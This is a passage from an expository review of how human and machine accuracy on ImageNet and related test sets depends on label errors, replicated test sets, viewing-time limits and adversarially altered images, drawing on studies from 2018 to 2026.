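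The researchers had run a small experiment to see whether new test pictures were also harder for people. It used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, for which they had also built a new test set. Nine graduate students labelled the pictures that were hardest for models, 500 old and 115 new. Four students did better on the old pictures and five on the new, and on average they scored 0.8 points higher on the new. With only 115 new pictures, each student's score on them could be off by about 10 points, so this was only weak evidence that the new pictures were no harder for people.

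### People kept their accuracy

The five ImageNet labellers provided a much better test, and their accuracy hardly changed. Four of them lost between 0.7 and 0.9 points on ImageNetV2 and the fifth, C, gained 0.5, while the three models in the table lost between 5.3 and 8.4. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is tested on. The shift here was small, and it was natural in that the photographs were ordinary and unaltered.

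With 1,000 images from each set, the estimate of one person's loss in accuracy is imprecise. The 95% interval for E's loss is about −0.7 to 2.3 points, compared with about 3.6 to 8.2 for FixRes. E may have lost some accuracy, but very probably less than FixRes did.

A's scores are evidence against the idea that people's accuracy changed little only because it was already near 100%. A made more errors on ImageNet than AdvProp or FixRes did. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, A's error rate rose from 8.1% to 8.9%, while FixRes's more than doubled, from 4.5% to 10.4%. On ImageNetV2, the least accurate of the five people was slightly ahead of the best model, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The other four were clearly ahead of it.

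More training data did not solve the problem either. FixRes was trained on roughly 1,000 times as many images as the standard ImageNet training set contains, but it lost 5.9 points, slightly more than AdvProp.

### Why equal scores hid the difference

D and FixRes scored almost the same on ImageNet, at 95.7% and 95.5%. Nobody could have predicted from those scores alone that D would score 94.8% on ImageNetV2 and FixRes only 89.6%.

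A simple model that Recht and colleagues used to illustrate their results helps to explain why. Suppose that every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill, s, and that difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. With a suitable choice of units, the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability between 0 and 1, using the normal distribution. Harder test sets have a higher μ, so every classifier's accuracy falls. But two classifiers with the same accuracy on one test set must have the same s, and so they must also have the same accuracy on every other test set.

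A single scale of difficulty works well for the networks, whose old scores closely predict their new ones. It can't describe both D and FixRes, because the images that became harder for FixRes did not become nearly as much harder for the person, D. One accuracy figure can place a classifier relative to others only if they share a scale, and it can't show whether they do.

The people and the models also prepared differently for the test. Developers usually train a network on images gathered in the same way as the test images, so it can benefit from regularities in how those images were collected and filtered. A person has spent a lifetime looking at cups and nails in other settings. Shankar and colleagues suspected that testing models on the kind of data they were trained on favours them over people, and the results fit. The labellers' ImageNet training does not explain their stability, since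 they too trained on images from the original set and none from ImageNetV2.

Labelling times are one sign that people found the new photographs a little harder. The labellers' median time was a minute or less for 756 of the ImageNet images but for 714 of the ImageNetV2 images. A difference of that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time. So people may have kept their accuracy partly by taking longer, which the models couldn't do because they use the same amount of computation on every image. A strict time limit might have produced a larger drop in human accuracy.

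### Was the new test set a fair copy?

The strength of this comparison depends partly on how ImageNetV2 was built. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a subtle error in the matching of selection frequencies.

Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognizable a photograph is. The problem has been compared to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If somebody flips each coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and seem to match, though they are still fair. The Flickr pool contained many poor photographs, while ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. If seven out of ten workers selected a Flickr photograph, its score was therefore more likely to have been raised by chance than the same score for an ImageNet photograph.

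When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the original measurements, ImageNetV2's average was slightly higher, at 73% against 71%. After correcting for the difference in selection frequency, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the models' average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

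ImageNetV2 is a somewhat harder test than its makers intended, which explains most of the models' drop in accuracy. This weakens the claim that models fail on a faithful copy of their own test. It doesn't explain the difference between people and models, because both classified the same photographs. If anything, it makes the human result more striking, because trained people with enough time lost almost no accuracy on the new photographs, even though crowdworkers found them harder to recognize.

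### The labellers as test subjects

All five labellers co-wrote the paper. The team explains that it would have been hard to persuade outsiders to learn 1,000 categories and label thousands of images, which is believable after Karpathy's experience. But four of the paper's six authors had also built ImageNetV2, so at least three of the five labellers had. Those four had suggested in 2019, based on the CIFAR-10 experiment, that new test images might be harder only for models, so they had some reason to hope for the result they got.

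Shuffling the two sets together made it difficult for people to try harder on one than on the other. Extra effort on both would raise both scores but leave the difference between them about the same. So the finding that people kept their accuracy across both sets is more trustworthy than the finding that some of them matched or beat the best model.

The labellers had also helped to write the answer key. Hiding their own answers and mixing in model predictions reduced the temptation to approve what they had said, and the dog judge gave them an outside opinion on the hardest dogs. But the review followed within days of the test, so a labeller might still have remembered an answer. Five people who had trained together and used the same guide could also have shared a mistaken idea of the boundary between two categories. The key would then have counted their mistake as correct and a model's better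 answer as wrong.

A, B and C had another possible advantage from having seen all of the test images during the first phase. The team kept them away from the data for six months and added D and E, who had never seen the images. If memory had helped much, the first three should have done better than the newcomers, but they averaged 94.3% on ImageNet and the newcomers averaged 96.5%. This can't show how A, B and C would have done without the earlier exposure, but the main findings don't depend on their scores. D and E both scored above FixRes on ImageNet, and their scores fell by only 0.9 and 0.7 points on ImageNetV2.

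The remaining weakness is the sample size of only five people. Treating the five as a random sample of similarly trained people gives an average of 95.2% on ImageNet, with a 95% interval from about 92.6% to 97.7%. FixRes's 95.5% is near the middle of that range, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the average trained person was better or worse than the best model.

The same calculation gives a much more informative result for the loss on ImageNetV2. The five people lost 0.5 points on average, with an interval from about −0.2 to 1.3. The interval is narrow because they differed much less in how much they lost on the new images than in overall accuracy. Luck in the choice of images could add roughly another point in either direction. Even so, the interval stays well below the models' losses of 5 to 8 points.

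These results come from motivated researchers who had prepared for months, with a guide and 100 example pictures for every category. Shankar and colleagues expected that longer training could raise human accuracy further, but they left open whether people with less training would be equally stable. Untrained people would get lower scores, but there is no obvious reason why they should be worse at recognizing a familiar object, such as a cup, when the photograph comes from a different collection.

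### What later models changed

Models have since passed E, the best of the five, on the original images. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) compared two newer systems with E on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, after a panel had revised some of the labels. The better system, Greedy Soups, scored 98.6% to E's 97.4%, a lead of 12 images. E had beaten FixRes by 18. Greedy Soups led 98.4% to 95.4% on animals, but E was still ahead on objects by 99.0% to 98.8%, or about one image.

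The drop in top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2 has shrunk but not disappeared. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) includes results for several recent image models. In most of these tests, the developers kept the model's visual features fixed and trained only a final layer to classify images into ImageNet's categories. For comparison, the first row below shows the best model from the 2019 study.

| Top-1 accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Points lost |
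|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2019 study | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ViT-22B | 89.5% | 83.2% | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 7.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 7.5 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 81.6% | 7.7 |
| Xray | 89.3% | 81.4% | 7.9 |

The recent models lose less accuracy on ImageNetV2 mainly because they are better overall, and only slightly because they are more stable. A curve through the older models' 2019 results, extended to a model with 89.3% on ImageNet, predicts about 80.6% on ImageNetV2. The recent models score about 1 to 2 points above that curve.

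These figures aren't directly comparable with the human losses of less than 1 point, because top-1 accuracy accepts only one label per image. If ImageNetV2 has more pictures with several valid labels, people's top-1 accuracy would drop on it too.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this explains much of the gap. The 315 models in the study lost between 6 and 14 points in top-1 accuracy. When any valid label was accepted, they lost between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than 1. On that measure, many models are about as stable as the five people were.

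However, the labels for the two test sets came from different projects. The ImageNetV2 project found several valid labels on about 48% of images, compared with 16% for ImageNet. A model is more likely to be right when more answers count, so the labelling may explain some of the missing gap. When Shankar and colleagues had one team label both sets by the same rules, the proportions were much closer, at 34.4% and 30.0%, and their models still lost 5 to 8 points.

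Incomplete labels can also exaggerate the loss in accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Vasudevan and colleagues checked 100 apparent errors that one of their models made on ImageNetV2, and found that in 47 of them the model was right or the label was faulty. The share on ImageNet was similar, at 44%. If nearly half of the apparent errors on both sets are not real errors, then nearly half of the gap between the sets is not real either. The remaining loss would still be substantial for models like those tested in 2020, but could be small for the best current models. To measure it, researchers would need to repeat the 2020 experiment with current models and people classifying the same ImageNetV2 photographs, and have one panel judge all of their answers.

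## Correcting ImageNet's labels

Suppose that 10% of a test's reference labels are wrong. A person who names every picture correctly scores 90%, because their answers for the mislabelled images are marked as errors. A model that is right on 98% of the correctly labelled images, and gives the same wrong answer as the label on half of the mislabelled ones, scores 0.98 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%, which is 93.2%. The model seems to beat the person by 3.2 points, although the person made no mistakes.

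If e is the share of wrong labels, a the model's accuracy on correctly labelled images and r the share of wrong labels that it reproduces, the model's score is

(1 − e)a + er

and a perfect person's score is 1 − e. The model comes out ahead whenever r is above (1 − e)(1 − a)/e. In the example that threshold is 18%, so reproducing one wrong label in five would be enough.

Many of ImageNet's labels are wrong in regular ways, and models can learn these patterns from training images that the organizers labelled by the same procedure. If the labels were wrong at random, no model could come near 18%, because it would have to guess one particular wrong category out of 999.

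Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found the original label valid for 43,964 of them. A person who named only objects that are in the pictures could therefore match at most 87.9% of the original labels. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet, matches 90.7%. It is wrong, according to the new labels, on 8.6% of the images that have a right answer.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to calculate r for 625 of the 1,000 categories. EVA-02 reproduced about 1,800 of 2,972 wrong labels, or 61%. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model (one that takes in pictures as well as text and answers in words), reproduced about 38%.

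Some of the agreement with wrong labels is ordinary confusion. One photograph of a sidewinder, an American desert snake, was labeled as the very similar Saharan horned viper until annotators traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Most people would have made the same mistake. GPT-4o's 38% may be closer to the rate at which anyone would make these mistakes, with the rest of EVA-02's 61% coming from its training on ImageNet. This split is rough because GPT-4o is a weaker classifier and matches fewer labels of every kind.

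### How models learn labelling habits

ImageNet's labels began as search terms, and workers only confirmed that each picture contained the thing named. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) repeated this confirmation step with other candidate labels and found that workers accept labels very readily. On nearly 40% of images, they accepted some other category at least as often as the official one. Even when they saw only one object, they sometimes accepted as many as ten categories for it. Workers like these can't have removed many bad search results, so the search engines probably determined a good share of the labels.

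The search results used to build ImageNet contain patterns that a model can learn. Photographs in the category "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a military uniform too, while photographs in the category "military uniform" seldom show the helmet. A model can therefore learn to answer "pickelhaube" whenever both appear. People tend to say that the uniform is the main object, which is sensible but is marked wrong when the label is "pickelhaube".

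In a sample of 10,000 images, Tsipras and colleagues found 2,156 with several listed objects, and for 650 of them most annotators chose a main object other than the official label. Models still matched the official label on those images far more often than if they had picked an object at random. Over the whole sample, the annotators' choice matched the official label only about 80% of the time, even though they chose from a short list that included it. With 80% as the human baseline, several models from 2020 would have counted as superhuman.

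*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) tested whether models had learned ImageNet's labelling habits by comparing them with an imaginary observer who knows every valid label for an image and picks one at random. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so this observer would match the official label only 29.9% of the time. Two strong models matched it 71.1% of the time. For "convertible", the observer would match 73.0% of the time, and the better of the two models matched 97.6%. A model could also beat the observer by naming the most prominent object, which wouldn't show that it had learned a labelling habit. But prominence doesn't explain the models' results on the 650 images where the official label was not the object that most people thought prominent.

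ImageNet has categories that nobody could tell apart by looking, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Peychev, Müller and colleagues sorted the errors of 962 models by cause in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024). Errors between overlapping animal categories were rarer in better models, and the researchers think these models had learned which of two equivalent names ImageNet's labels usually use. Missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors.

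The searches sometimes returned the same photograph for two different labels. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images that also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set with a different label. They could check the training labels of 331 of these images against a list of valid labels, and 219 were also valid.

### Three corrections, 2020 to 2022

Beyer and colleagues, at Google Brain and DeepMind, relabelled the full validation set, using six models to propose labels for each image. The researchers kept the official label without human review when all six models agreed with it, which happened for about half of the images. Five crowdworkers then judged the proposed labels for each of the remaining 24,889. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no label left.

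They then scored the original labels as if a contestant had submitted them. The original labels got 90.02%, behind two models, Noisy Student with 90.55% and BiT-L with 90.54%. The people who approved the original labels had only answered a yes-or-no question about one category, not classified the picture, so this result doesn't show that machines beat people at the same task. BiT-L also had an advantage because it was among the six models that proposed the new labels. Noisy Student was not, so the advantage can't explain the whole result.

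As models improved, gains on the original labels also brought smaller gains on the new ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 extra points on the new labels in the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 in the stronger half. This fits with newer models improving partly by learning the labelling habits behind the original labels. Errors in the new labels may also have contributed, because they keep even a perfect model below 100% and so reduce the measured gains near the top.

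In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 5,440 ImageNet images whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions. Five crowdworkers reviewed each image, and for 2,916 images fewer than three of them supported the original label alone. That is about 6% of the validation set, which is a minimum estimate of the share with label problems because the workers saw only flagged images. Experts then checked a sample that included unflagged images, spending 67 seconds on each compared with the crowdworkers' 5. They found problems in 16% of the unflagged images, so the researchers put the total nearer 20%.

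That 20% includes many images whose original label was right but incomplete. These make up more than half of the problems among the unflagged images. The experts' figures imply that the original label was wrong for about 9% of images in total.

Northcutt and colleagues also tested 34 models on the 1,428 images for which the crowdworkers had agreed on a better label. NASNet matched the most wrong labels but ranked 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 went from last to first. This reversal is partly arithmetic, because an answer can match only one of the two labels, so a model that reproduces many wrong labels has fewer images left on which to be right. Across the whole test, the models' ranking barely changed.

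So label noise of this size does little harm to a comparison between two models trained on the same labels, since both have learned much the same labeling habits. It can distort a comparison between a person and a model much more, because the person hasn't learned those habits.

In a study by Vasudevan and colleagues, a panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a model called ViT-3B had made on the 20,000 images that already had multi-label annotations from 2020. The panel decided that 298 of them, or 44%, were not clear mistakes, because the model was right, the picture was unclear or the original label was faulty. In one case, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found that the model was right.

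The panel judged about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes to be major, meaning that a person who knows the categories would find them obviously wrong. One was calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Major mistakes therefore made up only about 23% of the original 676.

This review raised the model's accuracy much more than the human baseline. ViT-3B's accuracy on the 20,000 images rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. Labeller E, the best of the five people tested in 2020, went from 97.3% to 97.4% on 1,000 of those images. One fair reason for the difference is that the 2020 team had already reviewed all of E's answers, while nobody had reviewed 221 of the model's. The panel accepted 140 of those.

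But the panel then went back over the other 536 mistakes and excused another 158, or 29%, many of which the 2020 team had already ruled wrong. It reviewed E's errors again only if a model had given the same answer. If the panel had also excused 29% of E's 26 remaining errors, E would have scored about 98.2%, and Greedy Soups would have led E by about 4 images out of 1,000 instead of 12.

### ReImageNet

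Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague released ReImageNet in August 2026. It has new labels for the whole validation set, with a box around each labelled object.

The seven annotators were between 16 and 50 years old and included dog enthusiasts, car buffs and people with a background in geology, but no experts on the wild animals that make ImageNet so hard. The researchers trained them on categories chosen for their difficulty and let them start only once their practice labels were good enough. Later, the researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same images without telling them, to check whether their answers agreed.

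The team divided the 1,000 categories into 97 groups of related categories, with a median of seven per group, so that nobody had to keep the full list in mind. Before labelling a category, an annotator looked through its pictures and wrote a definition based on what they showed, which often differed from what the name suggested. The category "tiger cat" contained striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

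The researchers had expected to finish the rules before trained people applied them, but they had to revise the rules during labeling. They first asked for every visible object, but an annotator who zoomed in could find a sock or a car wheel a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. They then limited the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. Annotators also raised questions in their group chat, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team added tags for toys, drawings and reflections, and revised the definitions. The annotators are now going over the images a second time with the finished rules, and the researchers expect only small changes.

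According to ReImageNet, the original label is wrong on about 12% of images, including the 3.8% of images that show nothing on ImageNet's list. Another finding is that 33.3% of images have several valid labels, compared with between 11% and 22% in earlier corrections. Part of that difference is probably because annotators were told early on to label everything. The mislabeled and multi-label groups overlap a little, because the original label on some multi-label images is not one of the valid ones.

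The 12% is less certain than the effort behind it might suggest. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared ReImageNet with the labels that Beyer and colleagues collected. Among images on which no annotator was unsure, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to Beyer's labels. For 86% of images, the two sets agree on whether the original label is right. These figures imply that the original label is wrong according to both sets for only about 6% of images, and according to at least one set for about 20%. A human score on ImageNet could therefore change by several points depending on which corrected labels the researchers used.

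### Who gains from corrected labels

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the original and the new labels, leaving out images with no valid label.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 |
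| SigLIP | matches images to text | 84.87% | 87.86% | 2.99 |
| SigLIP2 | matches images to text | 85.82% | 88.43% | 2.61 |
| SigLIP2-g | matches images to text | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 |
| DINOv3 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 |
| EffNetV2 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 |
| EffNet-L2 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 |
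| EVA-02 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 |

Correcting the labels removes points that a model earned by matching wrong labels and adds points for valid answers that had been marked wrong. In the 625 categories that Kisel and colleagues studied, EVA-02 lost 5.8 points and gained 5.7, so its score hardly changed. GPT-4o lost 3.6 and gained 9.6. Both gains include some images with no valid label, for which the study counts any answer as correct. EVA-02 had learned which of several valid names would match the old labels, so fewer of its valid answers had been marked wrong.

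The language models are still far behind on the new labels. Part of the gap may come from the test, in which they answer freely and a program matches each answer to the category name closest in meaning. But on the 2,763 images whose only valid label differs from the original, GPT-5.4 is right 46.1% of the time and EVA-02 35.6%.

Like the language models, people haven't studied 1.2 million of ImageNet's labels, and they say what they see. Correcting the labels should therefore raise an ordinary person's score more than it raises EVA-02's. Volkov and colleagues did not test people, so the size of the effect is unknown.

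### Errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

Researchers have built many other test sets from ImageNet's images or its list of categories. To estimate how many of their labels are wrong, Volkov and colleagues used two models that tend to make different errors, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and checked only the images on which both gave the same answer. That answer differed from the corrected labels on 4.7% of these images in ImageNet, and from the set's own labels on 11.2% in ImageNetV2. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, the excess must come from wrong labels in ImageNetV2, which means at least 436 of its 10,000 images are mislabeled. The same method gives minimum label error rates from 1.5% for ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, toys and other renditions, to 5.8% for ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier model had misclassified.

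The researchers conclude that derived sets "inherit and amplify" ImageNet's errors, because these conflicts were 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in them as in ImageNet. But the ImageNet figure comes from ReImageNet's corrected labels, so the comparison is evidence only that the derived sets have a higher error rate than ReImageNet. They may not have a higher rate than the original ImageNet, where about 12% of labels are wrong. The assumption of equal reliability is also doubtful for ImageNet-A, because its makers chose photographs that are hard for models.

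Builders of hard benchmarks often keep the images that current models get wrong, but a model also counts as wrong when the label is wrong. Guo studied this filter on ImageNet's validation set, where 66 classifiers all failed on the same 1,892 images. ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of them, and the original label was wrong on 61% of those, compared with 11.1% of all images. The filter therefore kept about one in five of the wrongly labelled images but fewer than one in fifty of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the images it kept were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a benchmark builder would want.

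About half of the 10,980 images in the ImageNet-Hard benchmark come from ImageNet. Guo found that for 32% of those, none of the answers the benchmark accepts is correct, so even a person who identified every image correctly could score no more than about 68% on that half. The best of Guo's 103 models scored 62.5%, which looks poor only if you assume 100% was possible.

The method of correcting the labels also affects a model's score. When Guo added ReImageNet's labels to the old ones and accepted either, the best model gained 8.0 points. It gained only 1.0 point, which is within the range of chance, when Guo accepted only the labels that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture. The first method would be a bad choice for a comparison with people because it still gives a model credit for reproducing wrong labels.

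ImageNet-A's labels look better, although the evidence is thin. One volunteer labelled 200 of its images without seeing any model's answers, and marked 60 of them as unclear. Of the other 140, 10% had a wrong label, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%. The error rate across all 200 would be 7% if every unclear image were correctly labelled and 37% if every one were wrong. The same volunteer had missed 4 of 14 wrong labels on test images with known answers, which suggests that the 10% is somewhat low. Guo concludes that ImageNet-A shows no measurable excess of errors over ImageNet's 11.1%, and one annotator's work can't support a much stronger conclusion. A low rate would make sense, because people chose ImageNet-A's images by picking out clear photographs of single objects from those that models had failed on.

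### When models help to write the labels

Models helped make all of these corrections. They proposed labels to Beyer's raters and flagged suspicious images for Northcutt's, and the Prague annotators saw 20 model suggestions beside each picture. Using these labels to evaluate models is therefore circular, and using them to compare models with people is even more so.

When models help correct the labels they are later scored against, the corrected key can favour them in several ways. It can omit good answers that only a person would give, as the first key of Shankar and colleagues did. It can also keep a mistake that all the models share with the original label, which could have happened on the half of the images that Beyer and colleagues accepted without review. And a tired annotator may accept a plausible suggestion. Volkov and colleagues hid which model a suggestion came from, but they acknowledge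 that suggestions may still have nudged people towards certain labels.

They reply that people and models together label better than either alone. Their main evidence is a case study in which Kisel and colleagues had annotators re-examine images where GPT-4o's answer differed from the new label. The annotators saw anonymous answers from GPT-4o, another model, the original label and their own team's label. In about half of the cases with a single label, the annotators switched to GPT-4o's answer or added it. GPT-4o's answers therefore exposed many errors that trained people had missed, but relying on them alone would have produced wrong labels in the other half.

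Guo's results support the second part. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, checked the same ImageNet-A images as the volunteer and together caught only one of the 14 wrong labels the volunteer had found.

The case study is weaker evidence that the final labels are better. The annotators being tested also judged the result, and no outside expert supplied an independent answer. They might also have changed many labels if they had looked again without the model's suggestions. Researchers could address both problems by giving one group of annotators the suggestions and another group only more time, then having specialists judge both sets of labels without knowing which was which.

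Specialists would help most with wild animals, which appear in more than a quarter of ImageNet's images. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that ImageNet's makers consulted no wildlife experts. Ecologists who reviewed the 269 wild-animal categories for that study found that 11.5% had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with another category. The Prague annotators used a website of expert-verified wildlife photographs but were not experts, so their labels are probably least reliable for these animals.

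## People who see an image for a fraction of a second

The five people who classified ImageNet photographs for the 2020 study could look at each one for as long as they liked. Vision scientists often allow far less time, and in several well-known comparisons of people and networks they showed each picture for a fifth of a second or less. Such short viewing times lower human scores, sometimes by enough to reverse the result.

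### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

People who hurry make more mistakes. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes the same pattern in animals from insects to primates. Sensory information is uncertain and arrives over time, so anyone who answers early has less of it. People also differ in how much accuracy they give up for speed, often without noticing, so two equally able people may get different scores. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* therefore warns against treating either speed or accuracy as a direct measure of ability.

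Experimenters can limit how long the picture stays visible, how long the person has to answer, or both. The experiments below mostly limit viewing time much more than response time, so observers may have seconds to think about the picture after it disappears.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a short view lowers people's accuracy. Twenty-four people saw computer-rendered objects, some upright and some rotated into odd positions, and chose between two names for each, so guessing would score 50%. Half of them saw each picture for 40 milliseconds (ms) and half for 150 ms. Everyone then saw the same pictures again with no time limit, and took about 2 seconds per picture.

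| | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

On rotated objects, people who saw the image for 40 ms did about as well as the networks, and people with no time limit beat the networks by 32 points.

The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage. The researchers had picked 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. On the other 51, the five networks averaged 80.0%. People's scores did not differ significantly between the two groups of pictures, so on those 51 people would have scored roughly 10 points below the networks at 40 ms and nearly 20 points above them with no time limit.

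Extra viewing time may not explain all of the improvement. In the unlimited test, observers had already glimpsed the pictures, and the two names were on the screen from the start. The researchers expected the earlier glimpse to matter very little because the task is so easy without a time limit.

### Why experimenters cover the picture

The brain keeps processing a picture after it leaves the screen. To cut this processing short, experimenters immediately follow the picture with a backward mask, a pattern such as a flickering checkerboard.

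Researchers show images briefly, followed by a mask, to compare a network with the part of human vision that most resembles it. In a standard image network, information passes through the layers once, from pixels to answer. Human vision also begins with a single forward sweep, but recurrent processing follows, in which later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones and neighbouring cells exchange signals. The comparison works if the brief, masked display leaves the first sweep intact and blocks the recurrent processing.

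Brain recordings give this some support. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) showed people 24 pictures of objects, each followed by a mask after either 17 ms or 600 ms. A program could identify the object from the brain's electrical activity in both cases. It did better with the later mask only from about 110 ms after the picture appeared, which fits a first sweep of processing that survives the early mask. The early mask also lowered people's accuracy in a two-choice task from 87.5% to 79.0%.

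*The power of the feed-forward sweep* adds behavioural evidence from a task in which people decided whether a scene contained an animal. A mask that began 30 ms after the scene had essentially no effect on the earliest correct answers.

Masking may disrupt even the first pass of visual processing. *Beyond core object recognition* lists competing explanations of masking, and in one of them the mask's signal travels through a faster channel and disrupts the picture's signal during that pass. If this explanation is right, a person who sees a masked picture gets less than one full pass, and the comparison favours the network.

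### Pictures altered to mislead networks

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model go wrong. With photographs, this usually means adding a faint pattern that people would dismiss as noise. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such patterns can also mislead people.

The researchers used photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, they computed a pattern that made ten networks give the other answer in the pair, such as "dog" for a cat. Each network had an extra layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The pattern could change a pixel's colour values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could see the pattern, but with enough time they could generally still tell what the photograph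 showed.

The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 ms, or 71 ms in some sessions, followed by ten random high-contrast masks of 20 ms each. They then had a little over 2 seconds to press one of two buttons. Besides the original and altered photographs, they saw a control version with the same pattern turned upside down, which adds the same amount of disturbance but breaks the pattern's connection with the picture. Two networks not used to make the patterns got 85% to 95% of the control pictures right, depending on the pair, and only 6% to 17% of the altered ones.

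The 2018 paper shows human accuracy only in a chart, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by much of the same team, gives the size of the effect. The experiment it describes has the same design and the same number of people in each group, so it is almost certainly the same one. People made more errors on the altered pictures than on the controls, with a 95% interval for the difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. The two networks lost between 72 and 89 points on the same comparison, an effect roughly ten times as large.

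In a further test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. They might see an airplane with a pattern that pushed networks towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of answers, they picked the one the pattern favoured more than half the time. So the patterns pushed people's mistakes in a particular direction, as well as making the pictures harder to see.

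Elsayed and colleagues limited viewing time partly because people with plenty of time would get almost everything right, making a small change in accuracy hard to detect. They had little evidence about longer viewing. They judged the pictures themselves and asked 13 people by email about one altered picture of a spider. According to their slides from September 2018, none of the 13 called it a snake, while four of the six people who had seen it briefly did. They offered two possible explanations for why people with more time resist the alterations. Recurrent processing may make people more robust in general, or people may be vulnerable to other patterns that one-pass networks don't help researchers find.

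Veerabadran and colleagues later tested unlimited viewing properly, with 50 people recruited online. In the cat-and-dog task, people made errors on 13.5% of altered pictures and 8.9% of controls. The 4.6-point difference is at the low end of the range for brief displays, so the effect does not require a time limit. The researchers suspect that the pattern sometimes hides a part of the picture people need, which would be ordinary damage rather than a shared illusion.

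They also showed people two faintly different versions of one photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. With changes of only 2 steps, 52% of people's choices in one experiment matched the version that networks favoured, compared with 85.3% of a network's choices. Hundreds of people took part, so the 52% is reliably above chance, but it shows only a slight preference between near-identical pictures, and nobody had mistaken one object for another.

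These experiments are good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivity to the same image features. They would make a poor baseline for claiming that a network resists tampering as well as people do. Even when people saw an image for only 63 ms, with a mask, they resisted these patterns far better than the networks did.

### How long a picture needs to be visible

Researchers can also use viewing time to measure how hard a picture is to recognize. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) defined an image's minimum viewing time as the shortest display at which most people recognize the object. They showed images for 17, 50, 100, 150 and 250 ms, and for 10 seconds. An ordinary 60-hertz screen can't show a picture for less than about 17 ms. People need roughly 250 ms to move their eyes to a second point, so the five short displays allowed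 only one fixation.

The pictures came from ImageNet and from ObjectNet, a test set of household objects that people photographed in their own homes. ObjectNet is designed to avoid some of the regularities in web photographs that models can exploit. The researchers cropped each picture around its object and followed it with a 500 ms mask. Mechanical Turk workers then chose from 50 categories, with no time limit. Slow answers tended to be less accurate, presumably because a poorly seen picture causes both hesitation and mistakes.

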